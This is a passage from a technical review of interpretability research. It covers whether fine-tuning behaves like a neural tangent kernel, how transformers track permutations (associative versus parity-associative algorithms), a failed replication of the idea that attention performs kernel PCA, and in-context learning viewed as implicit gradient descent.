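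But the theory doesn't explain the whole pattern. It predicts kernel behaviour where the pretrained model is already good at the task, yet the kernel did poorly on SNLI, where the pretrained model was much better than chance, and usually solved QNLI, where the pretrained model was close to chance. Malladi and colleagues call this mismatch a deeper mystery.

The criteria are also loose. If fine-tuning raises accuracy from 60% to 90%, a linearised model that reaches 75% passes. A limit of 2 on the relative distance seems to allow kernel entries to triple. Malladi and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. A pass therefore suggests that a kernel is a reasonable first description of fine-tuning on a task, but not that the kernel reproduces the model's individual predictions.

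Similar accuracy is even weaker evidence that fine-tuning behaves like the kernel. In sorting news articles by topic, the kernel did about as well as fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser, but linearisation failed, apparently because the learning rate that gave the best results was too large for training to stay linear.

An analyst who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can directly check how accurate the linearisation is. Standard software can evaluate the linearised model at the fine-tuned weights without retraining, and comparing its output with the fine-tuned model's output gives the error for that model and input.

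### Changing the training so that the approximation holds

A developer can also force the weights to stay close to where they started. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights, so that fine-tuning minimises

Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

They then bound the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linearised counterpart, measured as the distance between the two models' outputs on the training inputs. Let E be the distance between the pretrained model's outputs and the correct answers. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the outputs, meaning that moving the weights by some distance changes the outputs by at most L times that distance. Let L′ be the same for the gradients. After training for time t,

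gap ≤ b (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ), where b = 2L²E (4L′E/λ + 1)

The theorem assumes squared loss and gradient descent with very small steps. L and L′ only have to be valid within some radius r of the pretrained weights, and the weights stay within that radius throughout training if λ is at least 2EL/r.

The "+ 1" in b keeps the bound from going to zero as the penalty grows. It arises because the proof compares the penalised network with a linear model trained without the penalty. Suppose the network is f = w, with w = 0 at the start and a target of 1. With λ = 50, penalised fine-tuning ends at w = 2/52, or about 0.04, while the linear model trained without the penalty ends at 1. The gap is 0.96, even though this network is exactly linear and linearisation therefore makes no error. If both models had the same penalty, the gap in this example would be zero.

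The bound also keeps growing with training time and doesn't cover new inputs. Computing it requires values for L and L′. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues estimated a Lipschitz constant for RoBERTa, but it measures how the output changes with the input, while the theorem requires a constant for changes in the weights.

Their measurements are therefore more useful than the bound. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, which trains two small matrices for each weight matrix it adapts. Their loss and optimiser differed from the theorem's. The CoLA task is to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable.

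| Penalty λ | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy (%) | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 79.7 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 80.2 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 80.2 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| 5 | 1.39 | 80.4 | 2.64 | 91.5 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 79.6 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 1.06 | 74.6 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

A penalty of 10 reduced the gap by 24% on CoLA and 17% on SST-2 with almost no loss of accuracy. A penalty of 50 reduced it further but lowered accuracy by five percentage points on CoLA and two on SST-2. Weak penalties didn't reliably reduce the gap. On SST-2, it was larger with a penalty of 0.1 or 1 than with no penalty.

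Even the penalised models were not very close to linear. With λ = 10, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions on SST-2 was 0.43. If that is an average per sentence in nats, it is roughly the divergence between predicting a label with 95% probability and predicting it with 54%.

The penalty changes the resulting model. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues stress that their analysis covers only fine-tuning with the explicit penalty, although they believe ordinary fine-tuning sometimes has a similar effect. The theorem is useful to a developer willing to train this way. Someone examining a model fine-tuned without the penalty has to measure the linearisation error instead.

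Linearity is useful to developers because it makes changes to a model add up. In task arithmetic, they fine-tune copies of a model on different tasks and add the resulting weight changes together. If the output is linear in the weights, the combined weight change alters the output by the sum of the separate effects. In the network with output w², two changes of 0.1 from w = 1 each raise the output by 0.21, but together they raise it by 0.44 rather than 0.42. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) describes the linearised regime as central to this kind of model editing.

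### Forecasting results from the kernel's eigenvalues

If fine-tuning is close to kernel regression, the kernel may predict how well fine-tuning will go. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the kernel on 32 training examples and took its condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. For the largest dataset, Yelp reviews, this took about four minutes, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

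When the same set of weights was fine-tuned on four tasks, accuracy was higher on tasks with a lower condition number. The condition number was much less useful for choosing which weights to fine-tune on a given task. On Yelp, four choices of weights had condition numbers between 39 and 4,167, but their accuracies were all between 88.20% and 88.24%.

A more basic limitation of the condition number is that it doesn't depend on the labels. Shuffling the labels at random would leave the kernel and its condition number unchanged, although there would be nothing left to learn. A good forecast has to account for how well the labels match the patterns the kernel fits easily.

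Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, used a formula from 1978 that does this through the training error. It applies to kernel regression with a penalty ρ on large coefficients. Let sᵢ be the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix on the N training examples, divided by N. The regression leaves a share ρ/(ρ + sᵢ) of the i-th pattern in the labels unfitted. If m is the average of these shares, the formula is

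predicted test error = training error / m²

If half of the shares are 0.1 and the other half are 0.5, then m is 0.3, and the formula predicts a test error about 11 times the training error. The correction is large when the regression can fit almost any labels, because a low training error is then weak evidence that the regression has learned something general.

Wei and colleagues tested the formula on kernels from image classifiers of the ResNet family, most of them pretrained, while varying the penalty and the amount of data. More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms. Across the five combinations of network and dataset, the correlation between predicted and true errors ranged from 0.979 to 0.999, compared with 0.08 to 0.977 for a formula based mainly on the eigenvalues. A common measure based on the size of the fitted coefficients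 had a negative correlation in every case.

Wei and colleagues' analysis also helps explain why pretraining is useful. They found that a pretrained kernel spreads over more patterns than a random one, although one might expect it to concentrate on fewer. The pretrained kernel does better because the labels match its leading patterns more closely. For CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, doubling the training data reduced the error of kernel regression by about 8% with a pretrained kernel and 1% with a random one.

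However, the formula predicts the error of kernel regression, not the fine-tuned network's error. On CIFAR-10, kernel regression misclassified 6.7% of test images and the fine-tuned network 4.3%. On Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, the figures were 21.3% and 15.3%. An analyst with held-out examples can measure the network's error more directly, so the formula is mainly useful for explaining what makes a task easy or hard for the kernel.

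### Learning curves that kernels miss

The gap between kernels and networks can widen with more data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a convolutional network from random weights to tell dogs from horses in realistic synthetic images. With n training images, the test error was roughly proportional to n^(−β), so a larger β means the error falls faster as n grows.

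| Model | β | Fall in error from doubling the data |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical kernel at the start of training | 0.185 | 12% |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 14% |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 19% |

With 1,000 times as much data, the network's error would fall by a factor of about 8.3, compared with 4.4 for the infinite-width kernel and 3.6 for the empirical kernel.

Vyas and colleagues used the scaling under which the network must match its kernel at infinite width, so the difference comes from the network's finite size. The difference persisted at widths of 16 and 1,024, and with learning rates three times higher or ten times lower. In a related experiment with 4,000 training images, widening the network first improved its accuracy, then reduced it as the network moved closer to the infinite-width kernel. The limit is therefore a misleading guide to why these networks generalise well,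 since they do better further from it.

A kernel taken after training works better than the initial kernel, and it improves as the network sees more images. But when Vyas and colleagues took the kernel from a network trained on a fixed number of images and then gave the kernel more data, its error still fell more slowly than the network's. They also found that the kernel kept improving through most of training, while earlier studies had suggested that it settles after a few epochs. They don't claim that the same holds for every dataset and architecture.

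Wei and colleagues predicted how kernel regression improves with data. Vyas and colleagues show that a network can improve faster, which doesn't contradict the earlier findings because those concern kernel regression. Someone who used a kernel's learning curve to decide whether to collect more data for a network could therefore underestimate the benefit.

*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) reports that the match between a task's labels and the empirical kernel before training is a good measure of how hard the task is for a deep network, relative to other tasks. Ranking tasks by difficulty is easier than predicting the network's error, because a kernel can rank tasks correctly even if it underestimates the network's performance on every one.

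### Eigenvectors as candidate features

The kernel computed on N inputs is an N × N matrix, and each of its eigenvectors assigns one number to every input. In the lazy regime, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the patterns that a network learns fastest. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, proposes using them to identify features that a trained network has learned. An eigenvector may correspond to such a feature if it gives high numbers to inputs with some property, such as sentences that continue with a verb.

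The first test used a network with one hidden layer that adds two numbers a and b modulo 29. Researchers had already found that such a network represents its inputs as waves, such as cos(2πka/29), and combines them into waves in a + b. There are 14 frequencies k, each with a sine and a cosine, so a full family has 28 waves. The kernel's largest eigenvalues formed two distinct blocks of 56 eigenvalues each, so each block was the size of two families.

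Lin measured how much of each family lies within the span of a block's eigenvectors, on a scale from 0 to 28. The first block scored 27.54 for waves in a, and the second scored 26.53 for waves in a + b. Random controls scored about 1.8, close to the 1.9 expected by chance with 841 pairs of inputs (28 × 56/841 ≈ 1.9).

The first block is already there before training, so its high score is not evidence of learning. Lin traces the block to the way the inputs are encoded. The part of the kernel that comes from the first layer is zero for any two pairs that have neither a nor b in common, and a kernel with this structure has waves as its eigenvectors even when the weights are random. The second block is more informative because its match with the waves in a + b was poor at first and improved fastest around the time the network suddenly began getting unseen sums right.

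The 28 waves in a + b can be combined to form any function of the sum modulo 29 that averages to zero. The second block's high score therefore shows only that the eigenvectors carry information about the answer, which a network could have without using waves. The block also contained the waves in a − b, which are better evidence for the wave algorithm. The answer doesn't require them, but multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b produces waves in both a + b and a − b.

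A small transformer trained on the same task is a sharper test because it uses only a few frequencies, which depend on the random seed. The main run used two. The leading eigenvectors for individual layers scored between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4 when matched against waves at those frequencies, while controls scored 0.16 or less. The matches were much weaker in a run that reached only 67% accuracy on unseen sums. Lin used the known number of frequencies to decide how many eigenvectors to include, which an analyst couldn't do with an unfamiliar model.

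For the transformer's last layer, the kernel may add nothing to simpler methods. Lin shows that the kernel here is the matrix of inner products between the layer's input activations. Its eigenvectors are therefore the ones that principal component analysis would find in those activations without first subtracting the mean.

The most realistic test, on the language model Gemma-3-270M, also used principal components as the baseline. Lin took 1,024 passages from simple children's stories and labelled each by the grammar of the word the model predicted next. For each of 14 grammatical features, Lin used half the passages to choose the best of the top 25 eigenvectors from every layer, and the other half to score it. The score is the probability that a random passage with the feature ranks above a random passage without it.

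| Feature of the predicted word | Best kernel eigenvector | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel did better than principal components on 13 of the 14 features. With three other random samples of passages, it did better on 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13. The advantage is fairly consistent, though often small. The kernel may benefit from using gradients of the model's output, since the labels describe the word the model is about to produce.

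An analyst who already has labels could train a probe, which would probably find a better direction than any method that ignores labels until the last step. Kernel eigenvectors are more interesting for finding features that nobody has thought to label. In Lin's examples, the top 20 passages for an eigenvector suggest an obvious meaning. For one eigenvector, all 20 stop just before a verb in its basic form, as in "Lily started to". But these are selected examples, so they don't show how many eigenvectors are interpretable.

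Lin calls the method a "theoretically-motivated empirical conjecture" because none of the networks is in the lazy regime and no theorem implies that the eigenvectors should match features. The infinite-width theory motivated the method, but the evidence for it comes entirely from the experiments.

That evidence is so far only correlational, as Lin acknowledges. A large eigenvalue means that a small change in the weights can change the outputs in the eigenvector's pattern. It indicates how easily further training could alter the network, but doesn't establish that the network uses the pattern now. To test whether it does, an analyst could look for activations that track the eigenvector for verbs in their basic form, overwrite them with values from other passages, and see whether the model stops predicting such verbs.

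## How is a construction turned into a test on a trained model?

A construction is only a hypothesis about a trained network, but a much more detailed one than a kernel eigenvector. It specifies an algorithm and what the network would compute at each layer and each position in the input. An analyst can therefore predict the results of probes and interventions if the trained network uses that algorithm.

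### Why the proof doesn't describe the trained weights

One architecture can often solve a task in several ways. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) study networks that read a sequence of k operations and compute their combined effect. They construct recurrent networks that add one operation at a time, in k steps, and multilayer networks that combine neighbouring pairs and need only about log k layers. A transformer with enough layers could do either, so both existence proofs would apply to it without showing which method, if any, its trained weights use.

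Training can also fail on a task that a construction solves. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) uses an artificial language in which every text repeats a single token. Hand-chosen weights can solve this task for any vocabulary size, but training became more sensitive to the learning rate as the vocabulary grew, until no learning rate in the tested range worked.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers cannot learn parity once inputs are long enough. At those lengths, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many inputs where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, because flipping any bit changes the answer.

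### Four ways to track a shuffle

To test a construction, an analyst writes the algorithm as a series of intermediate quantities and works out where each should appear in the network. The analyst then does the same for rival algorithms, because confirming a prediction that all the algorithms share wouldn't show which one the network uses. An algorithm's signature is the pattern of probe and intervention results expected if the network implements it.

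Li and colleagues applied this method to models that track shuffled objects. The model reads a sequence of rearrangements (permutations) and predicts the objects' order after each one. Three objects have 6 possible orders, and five have 120. The task is artificial, but many other problems that involve tracking a changing state can be translated into it when there are five or more objects.

Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and go through four steps:

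| Step | Rearrangement | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the first and second objects | BAC |
| 2 | Swap the second and third | BCA |
| 3 | Swap the first and second | CBA |
| 4 | Move the last object to the front | ACB |

A sequential algorithm works down the table. Each layer applies one more step to the order so far, so the number of layers grows in proportion to the sequence length.

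An associative algorithm combines steps with each other before applying them to an arrangement of objects. In the first layer, position 2 merges steps 1 and 2 into "move the first object to the end", while position 4 merges steps 3 and 4 into "swap the first and last". In the second layer, position 4 merges these two results. Moving the first object of ABC to the end gives BCA, and swapping the first and last then gives ACB. Each layer doubles the number of steps covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps. Earlier theoretical work used constructions of this kind to show what transformers can compute.

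For three objects, a parallel algorithm can find the answer in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is, because it only has to track whether the number of swaps is odd or even and count rotations modulo 3. For five objects, Li and colleagues expect the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

The parity-associative algorithm first finds the permutation's parity, which is odd or even depending on how many swaps it takes to build the permutation. Steps 1 to 3 above are single swaps and step 4 takes two, for a total of five, so the final order must be one of the three odd ones (ACB, BAC or CBA). A network can find the parity in a few layers by counting the odd steps. It then uses an associative scan to work out which of the three orders is correct.

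### What should the probes and interventions find?

Li and colleagues trained one set of probes to read the current order from the activations at each layer and another to read only its parity. In a sequence of 64 steps, a sequential algorithm would have the correct order at about 5 positions after four layers, while an associative algorithm would have it at 16.

Their main intervention is prefix patching. The corrupted input differs from the clean one only in its first step. In the example, changing step 1 to "swap the first and third objects" changes the final order from ACB to BAC. During the corrupted run, the researchers restore the clean activations at the first few positions of one layer. They score the result with the normalised logit difference:

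NLD = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

LD is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 after patching, the two answers are equally likely after patching and the NLD is 0.5.

The number of positions the patch must cover depends on how far the effect of the first step has travelled. In the associative algorithm, patching position 1 is enough before the first layer. After that layer, the final position will get the first two steps from position 2, so the patch must reach position 2. After the second layer, the final position has the wrong answer, so the patch must include it. In the sequential algorithm, the effect of step 1 would have reached only position 3 after two layers.

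The parity-associative algorithm predicts a different pattern depending on whether the corruption changes the parity. ACB and BAC are both odd, so the parity is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, and patching should give the associative pattern. If the corrupted input instead replaces step 1 with a step that changes nothing, the final order is BCA, which is even. Once the final position has computed the parity, patching earlier positions can't correct it. Averaging over both kinds of input should therefore produce a region where patching restores about half of the difference.

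| Algorithm | Probe for the order | Probe for parity | Length of prefix to patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Accuracy rises steadily by layer | Rises steadily or stays flat | Grows by one position per layer |
| Parallel | Perfect after a fixed number of layers | Perfect after a fixed number of layers | Any length works at first, then only the whole sequence |
| Associative | Accuracy roughly doubles per layer | Roughly doubles or stays flat | Doubles per layer |
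| Parity-associative | Accuracy roughly doubles per layer | Perfect after a few layers | Doubles per layer if parities match, otherwise as for parallel |

### Which patterns did trained models show?

In most of their experiments, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, on random sequences of 100 permutations. Whether the permutations were of three objects or five, some of the trained models matched the associative signature and others the parity-associative one. Probing and patching always gave the same classification for a model, which is better evidence than either test alone.

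The researchers also tested predictions without probes or patching. A model that counts odd steps should have attention heads that focus on them. In a parity-associative model for three objects, two heads in an early layer put significantly more attention on odd steps than on even ones at 90% and 86% of the sequence lengths tested. In an associative model, no head did so at more than about 3% of lengths.

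On long sequences, parity-associative models also still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the order right, while associative models started getting both wrong at the same length. They also differed early in training, when parity-associative models learned the parity for all 100 steps before they learned the order. This doesn't contradict the proof that parity is unlearnable, because the proof applies only to inputs above some length.

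No model showed the sequential or the parallel signature, although both algorithms can be built. The absence of the sequential signature is not surprising, because Pythia-160M has only 12 layers. An algorithm that applies one step per layer could handle only about 13 steps, so a model that is accurate after 100 steps must be using a different algorithm. The absence of the parallel signature is more informative for three objects, because a parallel algorithm could handle any length with a fixed number of layers. The models learned only the part of that algorithm that finds the parity.

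The order of the training data alone could change which algorithm a model learned. The architecture and starting weights also mattered. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they were trained from scratch. Model size had little effect.

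Li and colleagues could also steer which algorithm a model learned. Models first trained to predict parity learned the parity-associative algorithm, while models first trained to predict the next item in sequences where certain permutations tend to occur together learned the associative one. An analyst therefore has to test each model, because two models trained in almost the same way may use different algorithms.

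The result may also depend on the length of the input. An associative scan would work the same way at every length it can reach, but *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers trained to compose permutations of five objects seem to learn largely separate solutions for different lengths. A signature found at one length should therefore be checked at others.

Li and colleagues describe the signatures as necessary but not sufficient, so a match doesn't prove that a model runs the algorithm. A mismatch is more conclusive, provided the analyst derived the signature correctly and the probes can detect the relevant quantities.

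### An algorithm that wasn't on the list

Li and colleagues know of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative algorithm. An analyst who tested only published constructions would have found that many models fit none of them well. Candidate algorithms must therefore come from studying trained models as well as from theory.

A candidate devised in this way may be less precise, in which case it makes fewer predictions that could turn out wrong. For example, Li and colleagues don't specify how the network combines the information other than parity, and this seems to vary between runs. In parity-associative models for three objects, the activations grouped the six orders into three pairs, each with one odd and one even order, but the pairings differed between models.

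Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, explain why parity in particular is a natural shortcut. They consider a network that counts the steps of each kind but ignores their order. For permutations of three or more objects, they prove that parity is all such a network can always get right about the result once there are at least three steps.

The same theorem covers other sets of permutations, for which the shortcut isn't parity. For example, a network that ignores the order of the steps can sort the 12 even permutations of four objects into three classes of four, but it can't reliably tell the members of a class apart. If it always finds the right class and guesses within it, it should be right a quarter of the time. Zhang and Li trained a four-layer transformer on this task. Between positions 17 and 100, it found the right class 99.96% of the time and the exact permutation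 24.98% of the time.

For all 24 permutations of four objects, each class has 12 members, so guessing within the right class should give 8.33% accuracy. The trained models scored between 8.30% and 8.36%. Zhang and Li also shuffled the earlier steps of each sequence, which barely changed the models' outputs at these later positions. These are strong tests because the theory predicts a specific accuracy without being fitted to the data, and the shuffling directly confirms that order matters little.

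Partial answers can also help distinguish step-by-step updating from combining blocks. Tracking only where object A is would be enough for step-by-step updating, because A's current place and the next rearrangement determine its next place. It wouldn't be enough for combining blocks, because if the network records only where a later block sends the object in first place, that doesn't determine what happens to A when an earlier block has moved it to second place. Parity works for both methods, since the parities of two blocks determine the parity of the whole.

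In Zhang and Li's survey of standard transformers, all the partial solutions were ones that blocks can combine, like parity. Recurrent networks also went through stages that only step-by-step updating allows. When they learned the 60 even permutations of five objects, at one stage they tracked the places of just two objects. Knowing those two places leaves three possible even permutations, and accuracy at that stage was close to one third.

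An intervention confirmed that these networks used the information. Zhang and Li found the few directions in the network's state that distinguish the places of the two objects, and replaced the values along those directions with values from another sequence. Over the next 50 steps, 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions were consistent with the places from the other sequence, as updated by the remaining steps.

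### Do the results carry over to ordinary language?

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on pretrained models that hadn't been trained on permutations. Their texts describe the contents of seven boxes and then give changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". The model must then complete a sentence about what one box contains.

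If a model updates the whole scene as it reads, its activations at the end of the text should show where every object is. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last token. Probes that predicted which box each object mentioned in the text was in were less than 30% accurate, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about were nearly 90% accurate, compared with about 50% by chance.

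Tang and colleagues also tested whether the model applies the changes to that box one at a time, in successive layers. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers, but they found no such shift. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant information from the text all at once, when it becomes clear which box the question is about. They suspect that their results differ from Li and colleagues' because their own texts name the objects, so the model can look them up instead of working out each intermediate state.

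The associative scan is therefore a poor default assumption about how language models follow events in a story. Linear probes could miss a state that the model stores in a more complicated form, but Tang and colleagues also have evidence from the models' mistakes. They found that the models handle removal with a tag that suppresses an object everywhere, not just in the box it was removed from. Such a tag should cause errors when, for example, another box still holds the same kind of object. They predicted several kinds of failure from this mechanism and then observed them. Cancelling the tag partly fixed the problem.

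### When trained models don't match the construction

*Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis* (Teo and Nguyen, 2024) proposes that softmax attention performs kernel principal component analysis, a classical method, but later tests did not support this. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, called the principal axes, and describes each point by its coordinates along them. Kernel principal component analysis does this after mapping the points to a space where a kernel gives their inner products. In the paper's proposal, attention finds the principal axes of the keys in such a space and outputs the query's coordinates along them.

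Part of this is true for any weights. Let g(x) = Σⱼ exp(x·kⱼ/√d), and let φ map queries and keys to a space where φ(x)·φ(y) = exp(x·y/√d) / (g(x)g(y)). If vⱼ is one entry of the value vector at position j, the corresponding entry of the output for a query q is

Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ = φ(q)·u, where u = Σⱼ g(kⱼ) vⱼ φ(kⱼ)

Every entry of the output is therefore the inner product of φ(q) with some vector u made from the keys. For u to be a principal axis, the values must have a particular form:

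vⱼ = (aⱼ − ā) / g(kⱼ)

Here a is an eigenvector of the centred matrix of kernel values between the keys, and ā is the average of a's entries. Attention performs kernel principal component analysis if its value vectors satisfy this condition.

A trained transformer seems unlikely to meet the condition. The eigenvector depends on all the keys in an input, but a transformer computes each value from a single token's vector, using the same matrix for every input. That matrix would have to produce the right eigenvectors for every image or text.

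Teo and Nguyen argued that training nevertheless leads there, but acknowledged that they couldn't prove it. Their evidence came from a small vision transformer. One measurement, the projection loss, fell during training. This loss is the average of ‖φ(q)‖² − ‖h‖², where h is the attention output. If the outputs are coordinates along perpendicular axes of length one, the loss is the average squared length of the part of φ(q) that they don't capture.

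Sarıtaş and Yıldız (2025), in *A Reproduction Study*, trained similar models and looked at the two terms separately. They found that ‖φ(q)‖² was around 0.001, while ‖h‖² was roughly a thousand times larger. A vector's projection can't be longer than the vector, so these outputs can't be the projections the theory describes. The loss, which they measured as an absolute difference, fell because the outputs shrank. If ‖h‖² dropped from 6 to 2, for example, the loss would fall by two thirds, but ‖h‖² would still be 2,000 times too large.

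Teo and Nguyen also tried to recover the vectors a from the trained values and check that they were eigenvectors. Multiplying an eigenvector by the kernel matrix scales every entry by the same factor, so they calculated the factor for each entry and found that the differences between these factors were almost zero. They considered the differences small compared with the eigenvalues they reported, which averaged about 40.

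Sarıtaş and Yıldız could not reproduce those eigenvalues. In their ten models, the averages were all below 0.0001. When the factors are that small, the differences between them are also small, even for vectors that aren't eigenvectors. To demonstrate this, they added random noise to true eigenvectors, and the resulting plot still seemed to pass the test. They also point out that recovering *a* from the values requires inverting a centring matrix, which has no inverse because subtracting the average from a list of numbers loses the average.

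They therefore worked in the other direction, computing the eigenvectors from the keys and comparing the values the theory predicts with the trained values. They did this for every attention head in ten vision transformers on 100 images, making 114,000 comparisons. None matched to within about 0.001.

That test is very strict, since the theory doesn't fix the order of the axes, and an eigenvector remains an eigenvector if its sign or length changes. Sarıtaş and Yıldız therefore also rescaled the vectors and paired each trained one with a predicted one in the most favourable way. The best cosine similarity for any model was 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match. Another measure, which ignores the order and signs of the vectors, was at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among nine language encoders, MiniLM reached a higher cosine similarity of 0.57, but the others were all below 0.5.

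The original tests were weak because the results could easily have been the same if the hypothesis were false. Outputs can shrink during training for many reasons, and the differences between small numbers are always small. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by working out what each rival algorithm would produce and choosing measurements that would distinguish them. Here, the obvious test was to compare the trained values with the formula.

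Teo and Nguyen used their theory to design a version of attention that is more robust to corrupted inputs. Sarıtaş and Yıldız don't dispute the improvement but attribute it to an added step that cleans up the data, which doesn't require ordinary attention to perform kernel principal component analysis. They also describe a related design, based on kernel singular value decomposition, that adds a term to the training loss to push the layer towards the classical solution. Without that term, nothing ensures that the trained values have the required form.

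## Do transformers learn from their prompts by gradient descent?

If a prompt lists a few film reviews with their ratings and ends with an unrated review, a language model can often supply the missing rating. Its weights don't change as it does this, so researchers have looked for a learning process inside the computation. One popular answer is that transformers learn in context by gradient descent. People have used this phrase for an identity that holds for any weights, for a construction with hand-chosen weights, and for claims about what training produces. The evidence that trained models learn this way is strong for small linear models trained on regression problems and weak for pretrained language models.

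### Rewriting the prompt as a weight change

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, consider a prompt with some worked examples followed by a question. For a query q, they split the output of linear attention into a part from the question and a part from the examples:

Wq + Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·q) = (W + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

Here W is the sum of vⱼkⱼᵀ over the question's tokens, and i runs over the examples' tokens. The examples have the same effect as adding a matrix to W. Gradient descent changes a linear layer in the same way, as in the dual form that Irie and colleagues used. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values vᵢ "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

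The equation holds for any weights if the layer has no softmax. The GPT models that Dai and colleagues studied use softmax, so for them the equation is an approximation with an unknown error. In deeper layers, W also differs from the matrix the layer would have without the examples, because earlier layers have mixed the examples into the question's tokens.

Learning from errors would also require the added matrix to depend on the error, but attention adds vᵢkᵢᵀ whatever the error is. A gradient step of size 1 on the squared error would add (vᵢ − Wkᵢ)kᵢᵀ, which is zero if W already returns the right value vᵢ for the key kᵢ.

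Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derive an identity that doesn't require linear attention. In a transformer block, the attention output goes into a small feedforward network, which first multiplies it by a matrix W. Let a be the attention output at some token when part of the prompt is missing, and a + δ the output with the full prompt. Changing W to W + M makes up for the missing text if (W + M)a = W(a + δ). The solution with the smallest sum of squared entries is

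M = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This works for any weights as long as a isn't zero, and M always has rank one. For example, let W = (3, 1), a = (1, 0) and a + δ = (1, 2). With the full prompt, the result is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. The formula gives M = (2, 0), so W + M = (5, 1), and applying this to a also gives 5.

Blocks with skip connections also need a change to a bias. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the identity to every token position, to later blocks and to the usual placement of layer normalisation. Dherin and colleagues found that, in a ten-layer transformer, the original and rewritten computations produced outputs that agreed to about one part in a million.

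### A description that fits every layer

But these rewritings also fit layers that learn nothing from the prompt. Suppose a layer adds the same fixed vector to its output whenever the prompt contains the word "bridge". The formula for M expresses this fixed response as a rank-one weight change too. It works equally well for random weights before training, and when a recurrent network replaces attention.

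Describing the weight changes as gradient descent doesn't restrict what they can be, because any sequence of matrices qualifies if we can choose a new loss for every step. For example, a step of size h on the loss −trace(GᵀW)/h adds the matrix G to W. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the interesting part is the form of the updates, which measure how much each extra token changes the attention output. But a loss derived from the update can't explain why the update helps.

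M also differs from a learned update because it depends on the token being processed, whereas fine-tuning produces one weight change that applies to all later inputs. In the example, a token with attention output (0, 1) gets the same result from W and from W + M, so M gives no information about the prompt's effect on that token.

### What the rewriting still lets an analyst compute

How much M varies between tokens depends on the model, and an analyst can measure it. Dherin and colleagues looked for a single weight change that could replace the prompt for many different queries. They used a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, fitted the change to as many as 100 queries, and tested it on 100 others. As they fitted it to more queries, the error on new ones fell toward that of the model with the full prompt. The identity doesn't guarantee this result, so it is evidence that the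 prompt acts like a reusable update in this model. The same test on a language model would show how well a fixed weight change could replace a long prompt.

The formula for M also gives the exact effect of any part of the prompt on one block, but computing δ requires running the model with and without that part. For linear attention, the terms vᵢ(kᵢ·q) give each example's contribution to the output without a second run.

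Dherin and colleagues also suggest comparing architectures by the size of their successive updates. With attention, the updates shrank smoothly towards zero as the prompt grew, while those of a recurrent network stayed erratic. They think this explains why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. However, softmax attention outputs an average, and the hundredth item usually changes an average by only about 1%. Some of the shrinking would therefore occur even in a model that learned nothing.

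The comparison with actual fine-tuning is more informative. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit updates and ordinary gradient steps on the same examples reduced the error at similar rates and pointed in similar directions. But two methods that solve the same problem from the same data would probably agree to some extent anyway.

### How one layer can take a gradient step

In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues make a more specific claim, in which the gradient step solves a regression problem stated in the prompt. Each token holds an input xᵢ and its answer yᵢ, and the last token holds a new input x and a zero. Suppose a linear model starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size η on half the average squared error over the N examples. Its prediction is then

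(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

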